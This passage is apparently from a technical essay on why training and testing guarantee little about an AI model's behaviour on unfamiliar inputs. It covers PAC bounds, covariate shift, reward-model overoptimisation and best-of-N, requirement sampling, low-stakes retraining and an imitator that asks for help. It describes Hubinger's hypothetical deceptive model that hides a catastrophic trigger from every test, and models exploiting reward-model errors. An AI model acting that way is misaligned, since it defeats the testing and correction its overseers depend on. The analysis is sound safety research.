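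A perfect record on test examples gives a much stronger guarantee than one on the same number of training examples. If the developers finalize the model before drawing the test examples, $H$ contains only that model, $\ln|H|$ is zero, and the bound becomes $\ln(1/\delta)/m$. About 665 error-free tests then give the same 0.7 per cent guarantee as 100 million error-free training examples. If the developers instead use the tests to choose among 1,000 candidate models, $H$ contains all 1,000, and they need about 1,660 error-free tests for the same guarantee.

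The bound holds for the red-seeking agent, whose error in mazes from the training source is zero, but it doesn't cover mazes with blue doors.

### Failures too rare to appear in tests

An average error of 0.7 per cent is acceptable if every error is a mislabelled photograph, but not if one of them is a disaster. The previous section considered an input that makes up one in ten million training inputs, which a training set of a million examples omits about 90 per cent of the time. If this input is equally rare in use, a model that handles a billion inputs will receive it about 100 times. By the formula for tests, developers need 46 million error-free tests to be 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in ten million. To be equally confident that the expected number of failures in a billion uses is below one, they would need 4.6 billion.

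In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. They note that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, a query that it refuses once may produce a harmful answer on another attempt. The chance that a query produces a harmful answer is called its elicitation probability, and researchers can estimate it even when it is tiny.

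Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. If $p_n$ is the level that only one query in $n$ reaches, $-\ln p_n$ falls roughly as a power of $n$, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies it by about the same factor. For example, suppose $p_{100}$ is $10^{-6}$ and $p_{1000}$ is $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, which is a multiplication by two thirds. Multiplying by two thirds again gives 2.67, and once more gives 1.78. The forecast is about 0.2 per cent for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7 per cent for the worst in 100,000.

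Jones and colleagues tried this on queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They report that 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third were too low, which is the dangerous direction. The method extrapolates from only the ten highest values in the test set and assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries.

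Extrapolating from elicitation probabilities would give no warning of a deceptive model that Hubinger imagines. The model takes the best-scoring action on every input until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, and then acts catastrophically. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody is known to have found. The model can check a proposed factorisation with one multiplication, but developers can't put the factors in a test because they don't have them. Every query they can write has an elicitation probability of zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Such a model could have a perfect record on any dataset that people can produce, though the example doesn't show that training would produce one.

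### Inputs that become more common

So far the new inputs have come from the training distribution $P$. Suppose they come from a deployment distribution $Q$ instead, but the right answer to each input stays the same (a covariate shift). Let $\ell(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$, which is never negative, and let $W$ be the largest value of $Q(x)/P(x)$. Then

$$L_{\text{dep}} = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\ell(x) \le W\,L_{\text{pop}}$$

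If no input is more than $W$ times as common in use as in training, the loss in use is at most $W$ times the population loss. In the previous section's example, the model failed only on an input that was 100,000 times as common in use as in training, and its loss rose from 0.0000001 to 0.01, which is exactly this limit. If a model's population error is guaranteed to be at most 0.7 per cent, its error in use is at most 7 per cent when $W = 10$. From about $W = 145$, the limit is 100 per cent or more, so it no longer rules out any error rate.

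If the population loss is exactly zero, the loss in use is also zero for any finite $W$. This would establish the "no generalisation error" premise in the repaired version of Wentworth's argument, for inputs that training could have produced.

For an input that training could never have produced, $P(x)$ is zero and the ratio has no limit. If such inputs make up a share $u$ of those in use, and the loss is never above 1, the most that anyone can guarantee is

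$$L_{\text{dep}} \le W\,L_{\text{pop}} + u$$

where $W$ now covers only the inputs that training could have produced. Suppose 2 per cent of the mazes in use have a blue door and some red objects. The red-seeking agent has zero population loss, so its loss in use is at most 0.02. It is in fact exactly 0.02, since the agent fails in every one of those mazes.

The middle step of the derivation is the basis of importance weighting, a method of training or testing for a distribution other than the one the examples came from. Developers multiply the loss on each example by $Q(x)/P(x)$. *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns that large weights make the results unreliable. For example, a sample of a million training examples usually doesn't contain the rare input, so the estimated loss in use is 0. If the input appears once, with a weight of 100,000, the estimate is 0.1. The estimates average out to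 the true value of 0.01, but none of them is close to it.

Developers also have to know $Q$, or at least the ratio. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much existing work assumes either that the ratio has an upper limit or that developers know it exactly. Neither assumption is safe for a product that people will use in unplanned ways.

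### Optimisation that changes the inputs

Sometimes training itself causes the shift. When developers train a language model on human preferences, they usually first train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how highly people would rate a response. They train it on the language model's current responses. Then they optimise the language model to get high scores from the reward model, and its responses change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the old responses and on the new ones.

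The earlier formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty shows how large the shift can be. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes that policy as an "exponential tilting" of the starting one, because it multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, where $r$ is now the reward model's score. If scores lie between 0 and 1, $Z$ is at least 1, so this factor is at most $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$. A reward model that is wrong about one in 100,000 of the starting policy's responses could then be wrong about up to about 22 per cent of the optimised policy's responses.

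This limit relies on bounded scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail badly when scores are unbounded. Raising a response's probability a millionfold, from one in a billion to one in a thousand, gives a KL divergence of only about 0.013 because the response is still rare. If the reward model overrates that response by 10,000 points, the average score rises by 10, while the average quality of responses hardly changes. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. If such errors make the scores heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence that are no more useful than the starting model.

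Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed, which suggests that the models' errors are too. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1 per cent of responses would have raised the average score by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They therefore think that KL penalties do not fully explain the success of current training, and that future reward models might have heavier tails.

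The same problem can arise even with bounded scores and no training at all. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a language model writes $N$ responses and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose 10 per cent of the responses are good, with a true reward of 0.9, and the reward model scores them correctly. One response in 10,000 is worthless but gets a score of 1. The rest are worthless and get 0. The average results are:

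| Responses sampled, $N$ | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The reward model's score keeps rising, while the true reward peaks and then collapses. The reward model scores 99.99 per cent of ordinary responses correctly, but a wide enough search nearly always finds one that it scores incorrectly.

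Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this mathematically in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They measure the reward model's accuracy by its mean squared error on the starting model's responses, $\varepsilon^2$, which is 0.0001 in the table. Best-of-$N$ sampling can make a response at most $N$ times as likely as before, so $W$ is at most $N$. By the frequency-ratio bound, the mean squared error on the chosen responses is at most $N\varepsilon^2$, and the average size of the error is at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. The bound on the average size is 0.1 for $N = 100$ and 1, the whole range of the reward, for $N = 10{,}000$.

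Regret is how much less true reward a method earns than some better policy. An upper bound on the regret of best-of-$N$ sampling contains the term $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, so the bound eventually gets worse as $N$ grows. In some constructed cases the regret really is that large, apart from logarithmic factors, so the bound's growth isn't just a weakness of the proof. In an experiment with maths word problems, accuracy rose at first and then fell as the number of sampled responses increased.

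Another of their theorems covers every method that works by sampling and scoring responses. Let $C$ be the average, over the better policy's responses, of how many times more likely that policy is to give the response than the starting model is. If $C$ is at least 16, there are cases in which no such method can bring the regret below

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

If the better policy always gives a response that the starting model gives one time in 100, then $C$ is 100. With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$, the minimum regret is 0.025. Low average error on the starting model's responses therefore can't guarantee a near-optimal result, however much computing power the search uses.

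Limiting the shift helps. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative to best-of-$N$ sampling that adds a penalty based on the average frequency ratio. Its guarantee doesn't get worse with more samples, but choosing the best penalty strength requires knowing $C$ and $\varepsilon^2$, which developers may not know. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies a similar penalty to the situations a policy gets into, and proves that optimising an imperfect reward with this penalty improves the true reward if the imperfect one meets the paper's definition of a suitable proxy.

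Developers could instead update the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this with importance weighting, giving more weight to the rated responses that the current policy is likely to produce. This approach beat the standard methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks, but it can't provide human ratings for responses unlike any that people have rated.

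### Testing a sample of requirements

The bounds so far take the loss function and the data source as given, but either may be wrong. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) suggest sampling both as well. They call their framework Aligned-PAC, after "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the branch of theory that includes the zero-error bound.

In this framework a requirement has a loss function $\ell$, a distribution of examples $D$, and a threshold $\tau$ for the average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive much as people do on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in hazardous situations. Let $T$ be a distribution over requirements. The aim is to find a model $h$ with a low probability of violating a requirement drawn from $T$:

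$$\Pr_{(\ell, D, \tau)\sim T}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\ell(h,x) > \tau\,\Big]$$

The thresholds stop a model from making up for a serious failure by doing slightly better on routine cases. Suppose one car predicts ordinary human steering slightly better than another, which lowers its loss by 0.001 on every input, but it hits half of all hazards. If one input in a million is a hazard and each collision adds 1 to the loss, the collisions raise its average loss by only 0.0000005, so it still has a lower average than the other car. But it would fail a separate requirement on hazards. $T$ can also give hazards a large share of the testing, however rare they are on the road.

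Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove several theorems about testing a finished model. In the simplest procedure, developers draw $n$ requirements from $T$ and $k$ fresh examples for each, and accept the model only if its average loss is within the threshold every time. With losses between 0 and 1, they need

$$n = \left\lceil\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil, \qquad k = \left\lceil\frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2}\right\rceil$$

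A model that violates more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the requirements by more than a margin $\gamma$ then passes with probability at most $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this takes 922 requirements with 35 examples each, or 32,270 examples in all.

The proof closely resembles that of the zero-error bound. With $k$ examples, a violation larger than $\gamma$ shows up at least half the time. Each randomly drawn requirement therefore exposes a bad model with probability at least $\varepsilon/2$, so the chance that none of the $n$ requirements exposes it is at most $(1-\varepsilon/2)^n$. A good model may fail by chance, particularly if its true loss is close to a threshold.

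Developers can use fresh requirements and examples to estimate how much a model's average violation differs between the requirements it trained on and the whole population. The number they need to get within $\varepsilon$ of the true difference, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. In general, no method can reduce this number by more than a constant factor.

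The red-seeking agent would almost certainly fail if 5 per cent of the requirements in $T$ involved mazes with blue doors and red objects, but it would pass every time if nobody thought of blue doors when constructing $T$. The guarantee assumes that $T$ faithfully represents what people want, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to construct such a distribution. They suggest that an AI system could propose requirements, but it might have the same blind spots as the model under test. Even a thousand requirements are of little use if nearly all of them are variations on the same maze. In Hubinger's example, no one could write the requirement that matters, because nobody can supply the factors of RSA-2048.

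The other open question is how many requirements a model has to train on before it satisfies those it hasn't seen. The testing theorems don't answer this, because they apply to a model fixed before testing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a training method that provably satisfies all the training requirements, assuming that some model satisfies every requirement by a margin and that ordinary training comes close to the best model for any weighting of them. The method trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements that the previous ones violated, and picks one of the models at random for each use. With 1,000 requirements, a margin of 0.1 after allowing for imperfect training, and 99 per cent confidence, the theorem calls for about 37,000 rounds. Each round trains another model, so this is more a proof of principle than a practical method.

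### Learning from mistakes in use

Developers can also keep training a model on the inputs it meets in use. In *low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers when this would be enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the model may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the damage adds up. The red-seeking agent would walk past the first few blue doors, earn no reward, and learn to go to doors.

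He makes this precise with two quantities. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that one decision can make to the total expected value, assuming that the AI behaves well afterwards. Let $k$ be the delay, in decisions, before the model has trained on a new piece of data. The goal over $T$ decisions is to lose no more than a multiple of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

compared with an aligned model. If $\rho k = 1$ and the multiple is 1, the total loss is at most 100 over 10,000 decisions and 1,000 over a million. The average loss per decision falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

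To see why training could achieve this, let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value if the AI outputs $y$ at step $t$ and behaves well from then on. Write $y_t$ for its actual output and $y_t^*$ for the aligned model's. Behaving well from step $t+1$ means giving the aligned output there, so $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*) = U_t(y_t)$. The total loss is then a sum of separate losses, one for each decision:

$$U_0(y_0^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big]$$

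If developers can score every decision by $U_t$, they can train the model to reduce each term. For convex loss functions, where every local minimum is a global minimum, theorems guarantee that gradient descent keeps such a sum at most proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ when the comparison model is fixed. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano expects a similar result for them because optimisation difficulties should hold back an aligned model as much as an unaligned one. He admits this argument is heuristic.

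This guarantee depends on the strong condition that AI systems cannot corrupt their training quickly or seize resources before people can retrain them. A model that waits for a rare trigger and then does something irreversible violates this condition, since $\rho$ is enormous. Developers also need a good objective, but nobody can compute $U_t$ exactly, and some decisions have consequences that take years to appear. Christiano adds that even a low-stakes world could go badly if AI systems changed it in thousands of small steps that people didn't understand.

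A later comment on Christiano's essay argues that existing techniques have more or less solved the low-stakes problem. As supporting evidence, it points out that accounts of AI risk now rely more than they used to on an abrupt and irreversible change. The comment doesn't cite any measurements, and even if it is right, those accounts describe the cases that Christiano's low-stakes condition excludes.

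### Asking before acting

Retraining corrects a mistake after the model has made it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a system meant to prevent mistakes. The system imitates a human demonstrator and can hand any decision back to the demonstrator.

An imitator can easily get into unfamiliar situations because its own actions affect what it sees next. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability 0.001 in situations that the demonstrator would get into, and a task takes 100 steps. The chance of a first mistake is then up to about 0.1. After that, the imitator may be somewhere the demonstrator never went and get all the remaining steps wrong. The expected number of mistakes can therefore approach 10, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't affect later steps. Earlier theorems deal with this by letting the imitator start again many times, which isn't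 possible if, for example, it crashes the only car it has.

The system of Cohen and colleagues starts with a set of possible models of the demonstrator and gives each one a prior probability. It updates these probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it takes the following actions:

1. It keeps the models that are still plausible. Going down the list from the most probable, a model stays in if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the total for itself and all the models above it.
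2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any plausible model gives to that action.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator.

The system takes each action with the lowest probability that any model gives it, and otherwise asks. In a maze with a red door, the models "goes to doors" and "goes to red things" both give the same action probability 1, so the system takes it without asking. When the door is blue and a red object lies elsewhere, each model gives probability 0 to the action that the other predicts, so the system asks. When the models disagree less, it asks only some of the time. If one model gives probability 0.7 to left and 0.3 to right, and the other gives 0.4 to left and 0.6 to right, the system goes left with probability 0.4, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability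 0.3.

This could work even for a trigger that nobody can test. Two models of the demonstrator might make the same predictions until the factors of RSA-2048 appear and then make different ones, at which point the system would ask. However, the guarantee applies to an idealised algorithm that tracks every model in its set. A neural network trained to approximate this algorithm might fail to ask, and its training record wouldn't rule that out.

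Let $w$ be the prior probability of the true model of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. While it does, the system never takes an action with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. They also prove that the system asks less and less often. If $\theta_t$ is its probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $|A|$ possible actions, then

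$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3 \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

In one simulation, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The system had about half a million models to choose from. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the agent for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. A client needs a recommendation in about three eighths of the steps, so the system asked about roughly 4 per cent of recommendations.

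The theorem itself guarantees much less. Suppose there are two actions, $w$ is 0.001 and $\alpha$ is 0.00001, so the true model drops out with probability at most 1 per cent. The right-hand side is then about $4.8\times10^{19}$, which would allow the system to query the demonstrator at each of its first 48 quintillion steps. Another of their theorems limits the probability of any event that would be very unlikely if the demonstrator made all the decisions. With the same numbers, that limit is below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about $e^{-3{,}600{,}000}$. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\alpha$ "unfortunate" and don't know whether a better proof could reduce it.

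They also acknowledge that the set of models has to include one that describes the demonstrator exactly, which they consider infeasible in many settings, and that developers have to choose $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$. The system may never completely stop asking, so somebody has to remain available to answer. Because it copies a person, it inherits that person's mistakes, and the theorems give no reason to expect it to do better than the person at anything.

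## How training chooses among models with the same loss

Large networks can memorise random labels, yet ordinary training on true labels usually produces a network that does well on new data. Something must favour such networks over the many others that fit the training data perfectly. This preference is called an inductive bias. In a small linear model we can calculate it exactly and check whether it also favours the behaviour developers want.

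### The smallest weights that fit

Suppose an agent in a maze scores every object it sees and walks to the one with the highest score. The score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where the input $x_1$ is 1 for a door and 0 otherwise, and the input $x_2$ is 2 for a red object and 0 otherwise. Red gives a 2 because the agent's camera picks up colour more strongly than shape. Training uses a single example, a red door whose correct score is 5, so any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fit the data perfectly.

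If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is

$$\nabla L = (w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)\,(1, 2)$$

This is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent that starts at (0, 0) can move the weights only along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). With a step size of 0.1, the first step reaches (0.5, 1) and the second (0.75, 1.5). Each step halves the error, and the weights approach (1, 2). Of all the perfect fits, this one has the smallest norm, $\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$:

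| Weights | Norm | Score of a red door | Score of a blue door | Score of another red object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5.00 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| (0, 2.5) | 2.50 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| (1, 2) | 2.24 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The same thing happens in any linear model with more weights than examples. Every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the final weights $w$ are too. Any other perfect fit differs from $w$ by a vector $v$ perpendicular to all the training inputs, and therefore to $w$. The other fit's squared norm is $\|w\|^2 + \|v\|^2$, which is larger than $\|w\|^2$.

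This bias often helps on new data. If the agent had a third input that was zero throughout training, gradient descent would leave its weight at zero, whereas a perfect fit picked at random could give it any weight. But the bias doesn't favour the door feature over colour. The trained agent scores a blue door at 1 and a red object at 4, so it walks past the door. If the camera picked up colour weakly, with $x_2 = 0.5$ for red things, the smallest weights that fit would be (4, 2). The agent would then score a blue door at 4 and a red object at 1, and go to the door. The training loss is zero in both cases, and training on extra copies of the red door wouldn't change which object the agent chooses in either.

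The result also depends on the starting weights. Suppose earlier training has left the original agent's weights at (4, 0), so it already values doors. Gradient descent then ends at (4.2, 0.4), where a blue door scores 4.2 and a red object scores 0.8. In general, gradient descent on a linear model with this loss ends at the perfect fit closest to the starting weights.

No equally simple result covers large neural networks. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) lists theorems in which particular combinations of loss and training method favour weights with a small norm, decision boundaries with a wide margin, or flat regions of the loss. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) reports that most such theorems cover only linear models or networks with two layers, and that researchers have found cases in which the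 bias of gradient descent doesn't improve generalisation.

### Double descent and grokking

Models with the same near-zero training loss can perform very differently on new data, as double descent shows. As developers make a model larger, its test error first falls, then rises to a peak around the size at which the model can just fit its training data, then falls again.

A linear model can reproduce the peak. Take 100 training examples whose inputs are independent, normally distributed random numbers with variance 1, and add noise with variance 1 to their labels. If gradient descent starts from zero, the noise adds an average squared error on fresh inputs of $p/(99-p)$ for a model with $p < 99$ weights and $100/(p-101)$ for one with $p > 101$:

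| Weights | Fits the training data exactly? | Error on fresh inputs due to noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | no | 1.0 |
| 90 | no | 10 |
| 110 | yes | 11 |
| 200 | yes | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | yes | 0.11 |

With 110 weights, there is little choice among the perfect fits, and even the one with the smallest weights overall may need large weights to reproduce the noise. With 1,000 weights, the fit with the smallest weights overall spreads the noise thinly over many of them. The table leaves out the error from missing part of the real pattern, and that error can grow with the number of weights.

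In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on fresh data for a long time, and then improves sharply while its training loss hardly changes. The maze agent can also keep changing after it has fitted its data. Suppose its weights are (5, 0), which fit perfectly, and developers add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, the weights drift along the line of near-perfect fits towards (1, 2). The score of a red door never moves more than 0.01 from 5, but the score of a blue door falls steadily. After about 980 steps, a blue door scores lower than a red object, so the agent has switched from the intended rule to the wrong one.

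In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) explain double descent and grokking with a single theory. They divide the directions in which a network's outputs on the training set can change into a signal channel, where training reduces the loss, and a reservoir, where it doesn't. They prove that error in the reservoir doesn't affect the network's predictions on inputs outside the training set. In their account, double descent occurs because noise moves between the reservoir and the signal channel as the network grows past the size where it can just fit the training data. Grokking occurs when the network's internal features change and a real pattern moves from the reservoir into the signal channel.

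The reservoir holds only error that training has failed to remove, so their theorem about it can't explain why a model at exactly zero loss generalises. A second part of the theory still applies. When training uses small random batches, a pattern that runs through all the data pushes the weights in a consistent direction, while random differences between batches push them back and forth. If training runs for 100 times as many steps, the consistent pushes can move a prediction up to 100 times as far, but the random ones move it only about 10 times as far.

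Litman and Guo turn this into a training rule that updates a weight only if $\mu^2 > \sigma^2/(b-1)$, where $\mu$ is the weight's average gradient over a batch of $b$ examples and $\sigma^2$ is the gradient's variance between examples. With $b = 8$ and $\mu = 1$, the rule updates a weight if the variance is 4 but not if it is 9. They report that the rule made grokking happen five times sooner. The rule would not protect against the red-door problem, because red things earn reward in every training example. The variance for colour is therefore zero, and the rule treats redness as signal. This is correct as long as new examples come from the same source, as the theory assumes for population loss.

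### Simplicity against accuracy

A bias towards simple solutions can be strong enough to outweigh a difference in loss. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, make this argument with singular learning theory, a mathematical framework that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same function. The theory mostly describes Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution $\varphi$ over weights and updates it on the data. After $n$ examples, the probability of a region $U$ of possible weights is proportional to

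$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

where $\ell_n(w)$ is the average logarithmic loss on those examples. A region can therefore gain probability through a low loss, or by containing a large volume of weights that are nearly as good as its best.

As the number of training examples $n$ grows, the volume of weights whose loss is within $1/n$ of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is called the local learning coefficient. For a single weight with loss $w^2$, the loss is below $1/n$ when $|w| < n^{-1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. For the flatter loss $w^4$, the condition is $|w| < n^{-1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. The range of weights that meets the condition is 10 times as wide for the flatter loss with 10,000 examples, and 100 times as wide with 100 million. A solution with a lower $\lambda$ counts as simpler because fewer weights have to take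 precise values.

Let $u$ be a simple solution and $v$ a complex one, with regions $U$ and $V$ around them. For large $n$, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is about

$$\ln\frac{p_n(U)}{p_n(V)} \approx n\big(\ell(v) - \ell(u)\big) + \big(\lambda(v) - \lambda(u)\big)\ln n$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that $\lambda$ is 10 for the simple solution and 50 for the complex one, whose loss is lower by 0.001. The two terms balance when $n/\ln n = 40{,}000$:

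| Examples | Log-odds for the simple solution, loss gap of 0.001 | Log-odds for the simple solution, equal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 275 | 276 |
| 40,000 | 384 | 424 |
| 100,000 | 361 | 461 |
| 527,000 | about 0 | 527 |
| 1,000,000 | −447 | 553 |

The simple solution is more probable until $n$ reaches about 527,000. At 540,000 examples, the odds are more than 100,000 to 1 in favour of the complex solution. If both solutions have the same loss, the first term of the formula is zero, so the simple solution remains more probable, and more of the same data only increases the odds in its favour.

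In the red-door maze, the door-seeking and red-seeking agents have equal loss on the training source. If seeking red things is simpler, collecting more mazes with red doors makes the wrong agent more probable. Including mazes with blue doors would help much more. Suppose that these make up a share $q$ of the training mazes, and that the red-seeking agent's logarithmic loss is higher by 1 on each of them. The loss gap is then $q$. With the same values of $\lambda$, the door-seeking agent becomes the more probable of the two after about 527,000 mazes for $q = 0.1$ per cent, 43,000 for 1 per cent, and 3,200 for 10 per cent.

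Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about a case in which the training data specify the aligned behaviour perfectly, so that it alone has the lowest population loss, but a simpler and less aligned solution has a loss almost as low. They think this is likely because human values involve many contingent rules, exceptions and subtle distinctions, while a shortcut that works on most training inputs may need far fewer. They add that compressing a model to run on a phone or robot sacrifices accuracy for simplicity, which could make the problem worse. The formula doesn't depend on which solution is aligned, so the same bias would favour the intended behaviour if that were the simpler one. Nobody has a way to calculate $\lambda$ for "does what people want" in a large model.

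The theorem also may not describe actual training, because gradient descent follows one path through the space of weights and need not end where Bayesian inference puts the most probability. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues on small networks, similar to language models, that learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. These networks first approached a simple solution that generalised, then moved to a more complex one that memorised. This order matches the formula if more training steps act like more training examples. The experiments also show that a more complex solution with a lower loss can be less desirable than a simpler one.

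Even where gradient descent favours flat regions, flatness doesn't guarantee generalisation. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied inputs made of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1, where the right answer is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by how much the loss rises, on average, when small random noise is added to the weights. For a two-layer network without adjustable thresholds in its units, they proved that all the flattest zero-loss solutions generalise well once the number of examples is somewhat larger than $d$. With thresholds added, however, one of the flattest solutions memorises the examples and outputs 0 for every other input. With 100 examples and $d = 30$, this solution fails on more than 99.99999 per cent of possible inputs, while another, equally flat solution gets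 every input right.

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training methods that seek flat solutions found ones that didn't generalise in the network with thresholds. In a third type of network, which rescales its internal activations, the same methods found solutions that did generalise, even though equally flat memorising solutions exist. Something besides flatness must have favoured the solutions that generalise, and the researchers don't know what it was.

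### Networks chosen at random

Part of the bias may come from the network rather than from gradient descent. A large network can compute the same function as a small one with many different weight settings, since many of the extra weights can vary without affecting the output. If a simple function explains the data, a large share of the weight settings that fit the data may compute something very close to that function. Yoshida and colleagues cite experiments in which randomly sampled networks that fit the training data perfectly generalised about as well as those found by gradient descent.

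They then prove a strong result about such random perfect fits. Let $d_\Theta$ be the number of dimensions in which the weights can vary, and $d_*$ the number of dimensions in which they can vary while giving the right answer on every possible input. A random perfect fit has exactly zero error on fresh inputs, with probability 1, once the number of training examples reaches

$$d_\Theta - d_* + 1$$

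Suppose a model multiplies its input by the product of three weights, $w_1w_2w_3$, and the right answer is 6 times the input. The correct weights form a two-dimensional surface, so $3 - 2 + 1 = 2$ examples are enough. With ten weights in the product, the correct weights form a nine-dimensional surface, so $10 - 9 + 1 = 2$ examples are still enough. A larger network therefore doesn't always need more data.

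The theorem assumes that the labels contain no noise, that some setting of the weights is exactly right, and that the network computes a smooth function of a kind that excludes the common ReLU unit. It also assumes that the training inputs spread over the whole input space. In the maze example, suppose every training object is a red door at varying distances, so its numbers are a multiple of (1, 2) and the right score is the same multiple of 5. If these doors are the whole input space, every point on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ is correct everywhere, $d_*$ is 1, and two examples guarantee a perfect score on all red doors. But a random point on that line could give a blue door almost any score. If the input space includes blue doors, the training data don't cover the whole space and the theorem doesn't apply.

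Madhow and Wang relax some of these assumptions. They consider ReLU networks of width $W$ and depth $D$, and suppose that a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ could explain the data. If one picks the large network's weights uniformly at random from all the settings that fit $n$ examples, the probability of a wrong answer on a fresh input is at most about

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and constants. For $w = 10$, $d = 3$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 30$, the numerator is 900,000, while the large network has about 30 million weights. This rule for choosing weights takes no account of simplicity, and nobody could carry it out in practice. Madhow and Wang study it to find out how much generalisation happens without help from the training algorithm.

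They also allow for some wrong labels. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the error with enough data is at most about $W\varepsilon$, again apart from logarithmic factors. For a network 1,000 units wide, this bound is useful only if far fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong, so it doesn't explain why networks tolerate much noisier datasets. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, instead give a bound that depends on the features a particular trained network has learned. They report that it is orders of magnitude tighter than bounds based on the size of the network or of its weights. Such a bound can in principle be lower for true labels than for random ones.

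All these results concern new inputs from the same source as the training data. They help explain why a network that could memorise its mazes learns a general rule instead, but not why it learns one general rule, such as "go to doors", rather than another, such as "go to red things".

### A narrow rule or a broad one

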